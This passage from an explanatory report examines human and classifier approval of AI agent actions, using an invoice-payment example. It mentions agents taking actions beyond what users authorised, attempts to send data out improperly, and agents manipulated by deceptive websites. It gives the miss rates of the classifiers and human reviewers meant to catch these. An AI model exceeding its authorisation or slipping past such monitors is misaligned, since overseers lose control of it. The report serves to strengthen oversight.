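Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Linking the steps seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. After adjustment, the 95% interval ran from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens.

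The volunteers therefore stopped between 45% and 76% of unsafe actions, a range that includes the 60% assumed for the invoice company's clerk. If a review costs $6 and the error rate is 2%, switching from the worst screen to the best would lower the approval threshold from about $670 to $400. But Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and an accounts clerk could do better or worse.

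Detection rates are no higher in some expert work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses improved this only modestly.

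People may also not realize that they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but when the tests passed anyway, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A wrong account number is likewise a fault that causes no visible failure.

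### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A clerk makes an error of commission by approving a payment to the wrong account because the agent proposed it, and an error of omission by overlooking a duplicate invoice because the agent gave no warning.

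Worry about human oversight of automation is much older than language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of an automated system lose the practice they need to take over when it fails. Hossain and colleagues cite Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias when they warn that people rely too heavily on summaries they can't verify.

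Recent evidence suggests that the bias is real but often modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29 assessments, correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement.

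People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people at the United States Military Academy on an identification task. Both groups ignored correct AI advice significantly more often than they switched to incorrect advice. But participants in both experiments formed their own view before seeing the AI's, which itself reduces over-reliance, whereas a clerk reviewing a payment request usually sees the agent's answer first. The military study also measured only errors of commission, so it can't show how often people overlook what the AI left out.

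*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the result and good reason to hurry. The invoice company's clerk knows the suppliers and so may be less prone to it, but a clerk with hundreds of requests to clear also has a reason to hurry.

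### Rare errors, volume and time pressure

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe. If only 2% of payments were wrong, reviewers as accurate as those with the experiment's best screen would stop 15 of the 20 wrong payments in every 1,000, but they would also reject 139 of the 980 correct ones. About nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. A clerk who kept hearing from colleagues that the rejected payments were fine would presumably approve more readily and miss more errors. Detection rates in experiments with many errors are therefore likely to be higher than in ordinary work.

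Checking less can be sensible when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked draft work against company accounts. Each look-up took 3 minutes of working time and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer caught 32% of errors with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It checked more when told that errors were more common. The study involved no human reviewers, but the same trade-off applies to a clerk who skims $45 invoices.

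People seem to make this trade-off informally. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well so far. One checked a system's work closely at first, then stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

An agent's past success is a poor guide to a run that has already gone wrong. A clerk who approves the agent's payments judges it mostly by how it handles ordinary invoices, but the payment on the screen may follow a failed supplier lookup or a mismatched order. The approval screen should show these errors, because they are the best reason to read the request more carefully than usual.

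Reviewers probably become less careful when they have a lot to review. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens with agents, so Turan had to assume a rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this loss of scrutiny "oversight saturation" and notes that it can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

Time pressure might affect the size of errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. Deadlines can also make proper review impossible. The median review time for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was 33 seconds, and at that pace 30 payments take more than 16 minutes. If they all arrive at 4:45 and the bank sends payments at 5 p.m., the clerk has to rush or hold some until the next day. An earlier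 cutoff for the agent's requests would give the clerk more time.

### Summaries written by the agent

An agent that has misread an invoice will usually write a summary that repeats the mistake. In the Marlow example, the clerk might see "Pay Harlow Packaging $12,000, matched to an open order, account taken from the invoice." The summary accurately reports how the agent read the invoice and doesn't contradict itself, so the clerk can't find the error by reading it more carefully.

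A polished summary may also discourage people from looking further. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a software change to the wrong problem report. If the programmer approves the link without checking it, later agents describe the change wrongly and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. The paper argues this without testing it experimentally, but the example shows how an early error could determine who reviews the work.

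AI-written comments can draw attention away from serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The reviews increased the number of minor problems the developers found but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

Hossain and colleagues' best screen takes its facts from software that records what the agent did, including which files it used to make a new one, rather than from the agent's own account. Such records can have gaps too. The monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, but the volunteers saw only correct statements.

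### Better ways to ask for approval

For an invoice, the simplest improvement is to show the scan beside the payment, with the supplier's name and account number marked. A clerk can then compare "Marlow" with "Harlow" in a few seconds. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is much easier than doing the task alone, as it is here. The scan won't expose a forged invoice, though, because the forger's account number appears on both the invoice and the payment.

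The company could also ask the clerk to type the supplier's name from the scan before seeing the agent's version, and have the software compare the two. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of pre-commitment because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. They note that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Typing also takes time, so the company might require it only for large payments and changes of bank details.

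Refusing a payment should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when correcting it took extra effort. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, the company should expect reviewers to approve some payments they should have refused.

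Another option is to approve a plan once instead of each action, which reduces the number of prompts and lets a person object before the agent starts. But a reviewer can't tell from the plan "match the invoice to an order, then pay the supplier" whether the agent will later read "Marlow" or "Harlow". Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Plan approval is useful for deciding what the agent should attempt, but the payment still needs its own check.

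In batch review, the agent finishes a set of related work and shows all the changes together. For example, the invoice agent could prepare the day's payments as drafts. A clerk could then see that two payments under different supplier names go to the same account, which neither payment would show alone. This works only if the whole batch waits for approval, and reviewing a list of 200 payments could be as tiring as answering 200 prompts.

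A person can also watch the agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people supervised recordings of an agent using websites designed to manipulate visitors. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of related research, supervision helps people avoid such tricks but also narrows their attention and adds mental effort. Watching an agent pay every invoice would take nearly as long as paying them by hand.

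### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A company can't learn its clerk's detection rate from ordinary work alone. It knows which payments the clerk rejected, but it may never discover some of the wrong payments the clerk approved, or may discover them a month later, as happened with the Marlow error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The payment software must block the planted payments even if the clerk approves them.

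A small test gives only a rough answer. If the clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. At a 2% error rate and $6 per review, that range puts the approval threshold between $370 and $830. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the interval to about 50% to 70%. Adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 invoices would raise the share of wrong payments only from 2% to 3%, so it shouldn't change the clerk's job much.

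The planted errors should resemble real ones. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. A company that planted only a $1 million invoice from an unknown supplier would learn little about whether its clerk notices one wrong digit. It should include errors from each step, such as misread names, wrong orders and changed accounts, and calculate a separate detection rate for each.

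A test of reviewers should also count the payments they stop rather than the doubts they express. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with the AI's wrong ratings but rarely changed their own. The test needs clear errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, because a reviewer who approves a debatable action hasn't necessarily missed anything. When Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one labelled 45 of 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe.

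Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking review times, since shorter reviews with a steady approval rate may mean that attention is fading. They may equally mean that the clerk has become more skilled, and planted errors can help distinguish the two. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse it to judge performance. They propose responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. A clerk who expects to be punished for missing planted errors could catch them all by rejecting far too many payments.

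### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

Several companies now have a second model approve routine actions so that people see fewer prompts. Anthropic's version for Claude Code, called auto mode, lets file reads and most edits within a project go ahead without review. A classifier checks whether the user authorised riskier actions. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the decision goes to a person.

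Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out improperly, and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Those cases came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

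That 17% can't be compared with the 24% to 55% of unsafe actions that people approved in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, because the tasks were too different. Anthropic says that auto mode is better than no approval at all but may be worse than careful manual review. It doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Other companies have published less about misses. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a classifier in the programming tool Cursor that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and they report that about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. They tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from internal work and on artificial dangerous cases, but don't report its miss rate or how often it wrongly blocks actions.

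*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI says that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of what it sees. As with the 93% for people, we can't tell from the 99% whether the reviewer is any good. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, says the system can make mistakes and should complement other safeguards.

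The invoice company could use a classifier to send its clerk only the riskier payments. Suppose 20 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and a clerk who reviews them all catches 45%, so 11 get through. If a classifier instead approves 900 payments, including 4 wrong ones, the clerk reviews the other 100, of which 16 are wrong. If the clerk still catches 45%, about 13 wrong payments get through, two more than before. The clerk would have to catch more than 56% of the 16 for fewer wrong payments to get through, though the company saves $5,400 in reviews either way. That catch rate seems achievable, because the clerk would have a tenth as many payments to read, and about one in six would be wrong instead of one in 50.

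Most published miss rates come from programming, so they can't supply these numbers for invoices. A classifier that checks whether the user authorised a payment may also be unable to detect a wrong account number. The company can test this by giving the classifier and the clerk the same planted errors and checking which ones both miss.

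## What can an agent's record show about its error rate?

The approval limit, c/(q × d), depends on q, the chance that a payment is wrong, which the company has to estimate from the agent's performance record. A log of 3,000 payments with no known errors may be much weaker evidence that q is tiny than it appears, because nobody checked most of the payments, many of them shared the same causes, and the next payments may be of a different kind.

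### What to record

| Field | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| Action type and amount | A new account is riskier than a known one, and $12,000 may be riskier than $45 |
| Agent version | A new model or prompt may make different mistakes |
| Position in the chain, and any earlier warnings | A payment after a failed lookup is more likely to be wrong |
| Whether someone reviewed it, and the decision | Otherwise the clerk's catches look like the agent's successes |
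| Chance of being audited | The company needs it to weight the errors an audit finds |
| Outcome: right, wrong or unknown | A payment nobody has complained about is not yet a correct payment |
| Date of discovery | It shows how long errors take to surface |

The log should record both what the agent proposed and what the company finally did. If 2% of the agent's payments are wrong and the clerk stops 60% of those, only about 0.8% of the payments that go out are wrong. A company that used the 0.8% to decide whether it still needed the clerk would underestimate the agent's error rate, because that figure already includes the clerk's corrections. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, acknowledge this problem in their own product, which lets an agent act alone after enough approved actions. They know of no way to tell from the approvals how often the agent would fail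 without a reviewer.

Evidence also goes out of date. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that covers one exact combination of code, model version and business rules, so any change cancels it. This is safe but limits how much evidence can accumulate. A company that makes 10,000 payments a year and updates its agent monthly would never have more than about 830 payments as evidence for the current version.

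Estimating an agent's error rate requires the number of actions it took as well as the number of errors. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair faults in a cloud provider's network and gain more authority based on measures such as their success rate and how often people override them. Malik reports "zero critical incidents" but not how many actions the agents took, and zero incidents in 100 actions is far weaker evidence of a low error rate than zero in 100,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% could be a small number rounded down.

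### Outcomes nobody sees

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses this example to explain selective labels, where a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Approval gates create the same problem. The company can phone a supplier to find out whether a blocked payment had the right account number. But if it stops a run at step 2, it can't know what the agent would have done at step 5.

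A gate's mistakes can therefore go undetected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a system wrongly gives an action a low score, blocks it, never observes the result and so never corrects the score. If the company's software blocked every payment to Portugal, its log would contain no evidence that those payments were fine.

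De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* why the usual methods for adjusting a biased sample often fail on selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the person deciding may know things that aren't in the record. For example, a clerk might reject a payment after hearing that the supplier has gone bankrupt. Comparing that payment with approved payments of the same size would be misleading, because the log doesn't contain the reason for the rejection.

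Errors in unreviewed payments surface late or not at all. Suppose 10 of last month's 1,000 payments were wrong, and half of all errors are discovered within 30 days. The log now shows an error rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is 1%. The company could wait 90 days before counting any payment as correct, but waiting doesn't help with errors that nobody reports, such as the Marlow payment.

### Auditing a random sample

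A company can fix this by investigating some payments at random, including ones that look fine. Suppose the agent made 1,000 payments last month. A clerk reviewed 100 of them, and the agent made the other 900 without review. The company investigates all 100 reviewed payments and 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, so each of the 900 had a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen. It finds 6 wrong payments among the 100 and 2 among the 90.

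To estimate the total, the company divides each error by its chance of selection. An error from the first group counts once, and an error from the second counts ten times, because it stands for ten payments:

6 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 26 wrong payments, or 2.6%

An audit of 190 of the 1,000 payments found 8 errors. Dividing 8 by 1,000 would give an error rate of 0.8%, which is too low because it treats the 810 unaudited payments as correct. The rate among audited payments, 4.2%, is too high because the audit included every risky payment but few ordinary ones.

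*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends random audits as the default because the evaluator controls the chances of selection, so the weighted estimate is right on average whatever caused the errors. The estimate for a single month can still be far off. Finding 2 errors in 90 audited payments is consistent with an error rate from 0.3% to 7.8%, or about 2 to 70 wrong payments among the 900.

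An audit has to establish whether the agent's action was correct, for example by comparing a payment with the original invoice and phoning the supplier to confirm the account. If the auditor only glances at the approval screen and catches 60% of errors, the estimated error rate will be 40% too low.

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use the same weighting in a system that sends every low-confidence decision to an expert and spot-checks a small random share of the confident ones. Without the spot checks, mistakes in confident decisions would go undetected. They warn that their guarantees may be weak when errors are rare, as payment errors should be.

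The estimated error rate can swing widely when each case has a very small chance of being selected. If each payment has a 1 in 100 chance of an audit, the audits will find no errors in most months and occasionally one that counts as 100. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) divides the weighted error count by the sum of the audited cases' weights instead of the total number of cases, which makes the estimate steadier but no longer exactly right on average.

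The company could also audit more where it expects more errors. In Ameur and colleagues' formula, the most efficient probability of auditing a payment is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the predicted error rate. Payments in a group with a 10% error rate should therefore be audited about three times as often as those in a group with a 1% rate. But the gain can be small. In one of their simulations, auditing everything at the same rate gave a variance only about 8% above the ideal.

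Targeted audits also work well only if past errors are a good guide to future ones. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated a change that left no trace in the visible records. With about 100 audits, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 93.9% of the time when the audits were uniform, and 88.9% when they were targeted using past errors. The simulation was deliberately harsh, but a new kind of forgery would be such a change. Uniform audits, with extra ones for new accounts, are probably good enough for the invoice company.

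A language model can't simply replace the auditor. Ameur and colleagues cite, but didn't rerun, an earlier analysis of three automatic judges that graded agents working on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest runs. A company whose runs were getting longer would therefore get a misleading error rate if it applied a single correction based on the judge's average accuracy.

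The judge is still useful alongside a random audit. Suppose it flags 12 of the 900 unreviewed payments as wrong. The audit finds two wrong payments, of which the judge flagged one and missed the other, and shows that the judge flagged no correct payments. The company adds 10 for the missed error and estimates that 22 of the 900 payments are wrong. If the judge is good, such corrections will be small and the estimate will be steadier than one from the audit alone.

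### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the company has audited n payments and all of them were right. If the true error rate is q and the payments are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Payments, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
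| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A record of 299 payments with no errors supports the claim that an agent's error rate is below 1%, and a record of 2,995 supports the claim that it is below 0.1%, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Taneja and Weber use the first row to criticise the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. They also warn that 25.9% is the highest error rate that ten clean payments can't rule out, not the chance that the eleventh will be wrong. Ten payments are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

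Even a good agent can fail a test that requires a run without errors. An agent that makes one error per 1,000 payments on average has a 74% chance of completing 300 payments without an error, but only a 5% chance of completing 3,000. An agent is therefore likely to prove that its error rate is below 0.1% only if its true rate is far lower.

The company must also decide in advance when to check the agent's record. If it restarts the count after every error, even an agent that is wrong 1% of the time will eventually make 300 correct payments in a row. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 tasks each, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every task. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. Intervals from a method designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider. Even that method requires that the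 agent doesn't change and that tasks are drawn independently.

### A record with a few errors

Now suppose 3 of 300 audited payments were wrong. The observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be higher. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives an exact upper bound using a beta distribution, a curve that describes how likely different rates are. For k errors in n payments, the 95% bound is the value below which 95% of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) curve lies. For 3 errors in 300, it is about 2.6%.

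The Bayesian version starts with a view of the error rate and updates it. If the company's starting view is Beta(a, b), then after k errors in n payments its view becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with an average of

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every error rate is equally likely. A Beta(2, 98) prior has a mean of 2% and carries as much weight as 100 payments, which might suit a company that has tested an earlier version of the agent.

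| Starting view | Errors in 300 payments | Average estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 3 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Beta(2, 98) | 0 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Beta(2, 98) | 3 | 1.25% | 2.3% |

When 300 payments contain no errors, the starting view has a modest effect on the upper bound but a larger effect on the average, which is the figure the cost rule strictly uses. With a $6 review and a 60% detection rate, the 0.33% average gives a limit of about $3,000, while the 1.0% upper bound gives $1,000. The higher limit has the lower expected cost if the starting view is sound. A company with little basis for its starting view should use the upper bound, even though this will lead to some unnecessary reviews.

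### Actions that share a cause

All these bounds assume that each payment is an independent test of the agent. Suppose the record contains 1,000 payments from 100 runs, with ten payments in each run. An outdated supplier file could cause errors in several payments in one run, so ten correct payments from the same run are weaker evidence of a low error rate than ten from different runs.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the payments in a run are no more alike than payments from different runs, and 1 if all ten are always right or wrong together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect, which comes from survey research in the 1960s. For B actions per run, it is

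1 + ρ(B − 1)

With ten payments per run and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. The 1,000 payments carry about as much information as 1,000/3.7 ≈ 270 independent ones.

Kaur points out that this correction is an approximation for the variance and recommends a beta-binomial model for upper bounds. In that model, each run has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 1,000 payments without an error, the choice makes a considerable difference:

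| Assumption | 95% upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| All payments independent | 0.30% | $3,340 |
| Correlation 0.3, beta-binomial | 0.69% | $1,450 |
| Correlation 0.3, treated as 270 payments | 1.1% | $910 |
| Each run entirely right or entirely wrong | 3.0% | $340 |

The company can't estimate the correlation from a record with no errors, because that requires comparing errors. It has to take a value from earlier versions of the agent or from planted faults, or assume a cautious one.

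Correlation among results from the same task varies widely, and the higher it is, the less evidence each repeated result adds. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) reports correlations of 0 to 0.60 among results from the same customer-service task, so 31 cases were worth between 21 and 31 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times. Those ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so all ten were worth fewer than two independent ones. Asking an agent to process the same test invoice ten times therefore adds much less evidence than giving it ten different invoices.

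Tuan and Sanyal describe a bank's agent that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It ran alongside the bank's normal process and handled 27 cases correctly, but missed two matches. A setting that dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names seems to have caused both misses. An error rate estimated from those few cases would mean little, because the risk depended on how many of the bank's next customers had such names.

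Shared causes weaken voting, and they also make it dangerous to multiply rates from separate records. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two stages that each succeed with probability r. One hidden cause decides every attempt, so both stages succeed or fail together. Multiplying their average rates gives r² as the probability that both succeed, but the actual probability is r.

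### Easy payments hide hard ones

Suppose the agent pays 900 typed invoices without an error and gets 4 of 100 scanned ones wrong.

| Invoices | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.91% | $1,100 |
| Typed | 0 in 900 | 0% | 0.33% | $3,000 |
| Scanned | 4 in 100 | 4.0% | 8.9% | $110 |

The combined limit is ten times too high for scans and unnecessarily low for typed invoices.

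The same problem affects payments that follow an earlier error. Suppose the company has 3,000 clean payments, but only 30 of them came after a warning such as a failed lookup or a mismatched order. Those 30 support an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate after a warning, and so a limit of about $105, even though the other 2,970 were also clean. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues discuss tests that start an agent from a prepared state partway through a task. They point out that the results apply to real use only if the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, which the test can't confirm. They were studying dangerous abilities, where success is the bad outcome, but the invoice company makes the same assumption about errors if it tests step 5 only with correct inputs from step 4.

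Splitting the record by category loosens the bound on each error rate. If 3,000 clean payments are divided equally among ten categories, each category has only 300, and its bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. More categories also make it more likely that some will pass by luck. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator who applied a 95% standard separately to 100 categories should expect to trust about five wrongly. That is the worst case, in which every category's true error rate is at the limit, but it is a good reason to split the record only where errors plausibly differ.

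### From a bound to a dollar limit

If a review costs $6 and catches 60% of errors, the limit is $10 divided by the error rate. After 300 clean payments, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, which gives a limit of $1,000. After 3,000, the upper bound is 0.1% and the limit is $10,000.

The company shouldn't trust the $10,000 figure if every payment in the record was below $500. An agent that pays every small invoice correctly but would send every large payment to the wrong account would have the same record. Kaur proves more generally that, in safety tests, a clean result on one mix of cases puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. The $1,000 figure has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it is closer to the payments in the record.

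Large payments may be different because they can involve deposits, part deliveries or contracts that the agent rarely sees, and because they attract forgers. A few correct large payments wouldn't be enough to rule this out. If the record also included 20 correct payments of around $10,000, those 20 alone would support an upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate, which gives a limit of $72.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) states that, to judge a rule for releasing an AI system's answers, an organisation has to measure errors among the answers the rule would release. Raising the limit from $500 to $1,000 releases payments between those amounts, so the company needs evidence from that range. It can collect this evidence safely while the clerk still approves every such payment, by logging the agent's proposals and auditing whether they were right.

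Each range then has to justify its own limit:

| Payments in the range | Highest acceptable error rate at the top | Clean payments needed in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | 2% | 149 |
| $500 to $1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Larger payments require more evidence, but there are usually fewer of them. If the company makes 200 payments a year between $5,000 and $10,000, it would need 15 years of those payments without an error to have enough evidence, and no version of the agent will be in use that long. A person should keep approving the large payments unless the company has good evidence that the agent handles large and small ones in the same way.

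## Can a threshold set from past runs come with a guarantee?

A binomial bound tests whether a particular limit is safe. Conformal risk control instead starts from the error rate a company will accept and finds the loosest limit that its past payments support. The method's mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent works or how good it is. But the guarantee covers less than people may expect, and it holds only while new payments resemble the old ones.

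### Choosing the cutoff

The company first gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1. The score should rise when something looks wrong, such as a new account, a failed lookup or an order for a different amount. The company then takes n past payments whose true outcomes it knows. For each possible cutoff, it works out the average loss if every payment scoring at or below the cutoff had gone out without review. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that it can use the most permissive cutoff for which

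(n × observed average loss + maximum loss)/(n + 1) ≤ target

If the company only counts errors, a wrong payment that passes has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0. The top line is then the number of wrong payments that pass, plus one.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, use the method to decide which of a language model's answers to mathematics problems to submit. With 300 records and a target of 6.5%, at most 18 wrong answers may pass, because 19/301 is 6.3% and 20/301 is 6.6%. With invented scores for 300 payments, the choice might look like this:

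| Cutoff | Payments that pass | Wrong payments that pass | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 4 | 5/301 = 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 190 | 11 | 12/301 = 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 225 | 18 | 19/301 = 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 250 | 24 | 25/301 = 8.3% |

The company would choose 0.5 and send every payment with a higher score to a clerk.

The added 1 stands for the next payment. If that payment is of the same kind as the other 300, each of the 301 is equally likely to come last, so the next payment's expected loss is the average over all 301. The company doesn't yet know how the next payment will turn out, so the formula uses the worst possible outcome for it.

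This guarantee holds even with a poor risk score, but the company can let fewer payments through. Suppose 40 of the 300 payments were wrong. With random scores, the company would reach 18 errors after letting through only about 135 payments, instead of 225.

### What the guarantee covers

The 6.3% is a share of all payments, including those the clerk reviews. Of the 225 payments in the table that pass without review, 8% are wrong. The guarantee would be the same if only 30 payments passed and 18 of them, or 60%, were wrong.

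This gap can be large. In one of Chen and Li's tests, the model submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems, which met the 6.5% target. But it submitted right answers to only 16.7% of them, so about 26% of its submitted answers were wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of records, and a company has only one set. When Chen and Li divided their data at random 2,000 times, the rate of wrong submissions averaged 6.4% on one set of problems and 6.3% on another. But in eight of 36 individual tests with targets of 6.5% or 10%, the rate was above the target. Some of these misses may be due to chance variation in the test problems, but a company could easily have a year in which its rate is above the target too.

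Finally, the guarantee covers only the errors that the company's auditors find, so the true rate may be higher.

### A guarantee with a stated confidence

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for a company that wants to be confident in the cutoff it actually chose. For each cutoff it tests, the company assumes that the true error rate is above the target and checks whether the record is strong enough to reject that assumption. It can test the cutoffs from strictest to loosest and stop the first time it fails to reject the assumption, without adjusting for the number of tests. If it accepts a 10% chance of being wrong, it can be 90% confident that the true rate at its chosen cutoff is within the target.

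This requires a better record. With 300 payments and a 6.5% target, an exact binomial test at 90% confidence allows a cutoff to let through at most 13 wrong payments instead of 18. Sometimes no cutoff meets this limit, and the company has to keep reviewing every payment.

Learn-then-Test can also control the error rate among payments that pass without review, which ordinary conformal risk control can't. The ordinary method requires a loss that never rises when the cutoff becomes stricter. The number of wrong payments that pass meets this condition, but the share of passing payments that are wrong doesn't, because a stricter cutoff might hold back mostly correct payments. The condition can also fail if the clerk gets tired, since a stricter cutoff means more reviews and perhaps more missed errors. When the condition fails, the expected loss can be close to the maximum whatever the target.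 Later work, including *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), extends the method to losses that don't meet the condition.

Controlling the error rate among accepted cases takes a lot of data. Chen and Li calculate that a 10% error target at 90% confidence requires at least 44 accepted answers without an error, when ten cutoffs are tested with a simple correction for multiple tests. On the harder of their two problem sets, Learn-then-Test approved a cutoff in only 3 of 72 attempts with their main score, all for a 30% target.

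### Why the run is often the right unit

If the company sets a 2% target separately for each of the invoice agent's six steps, up to 12% of runs could contain a wrong step that passed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applying the conformal method to each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole run. A cutoff at step 2 also changes which invoices reach step 5, so old records of step 5 may no longer be representative.

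Checking only the last step doesn't solve the problem, because it would miss errors like the one in the Marlow case.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore apply conformal risk control to complete runs. Each step gets a risk score from 0 to 1, and the score for a run of T steps is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T)

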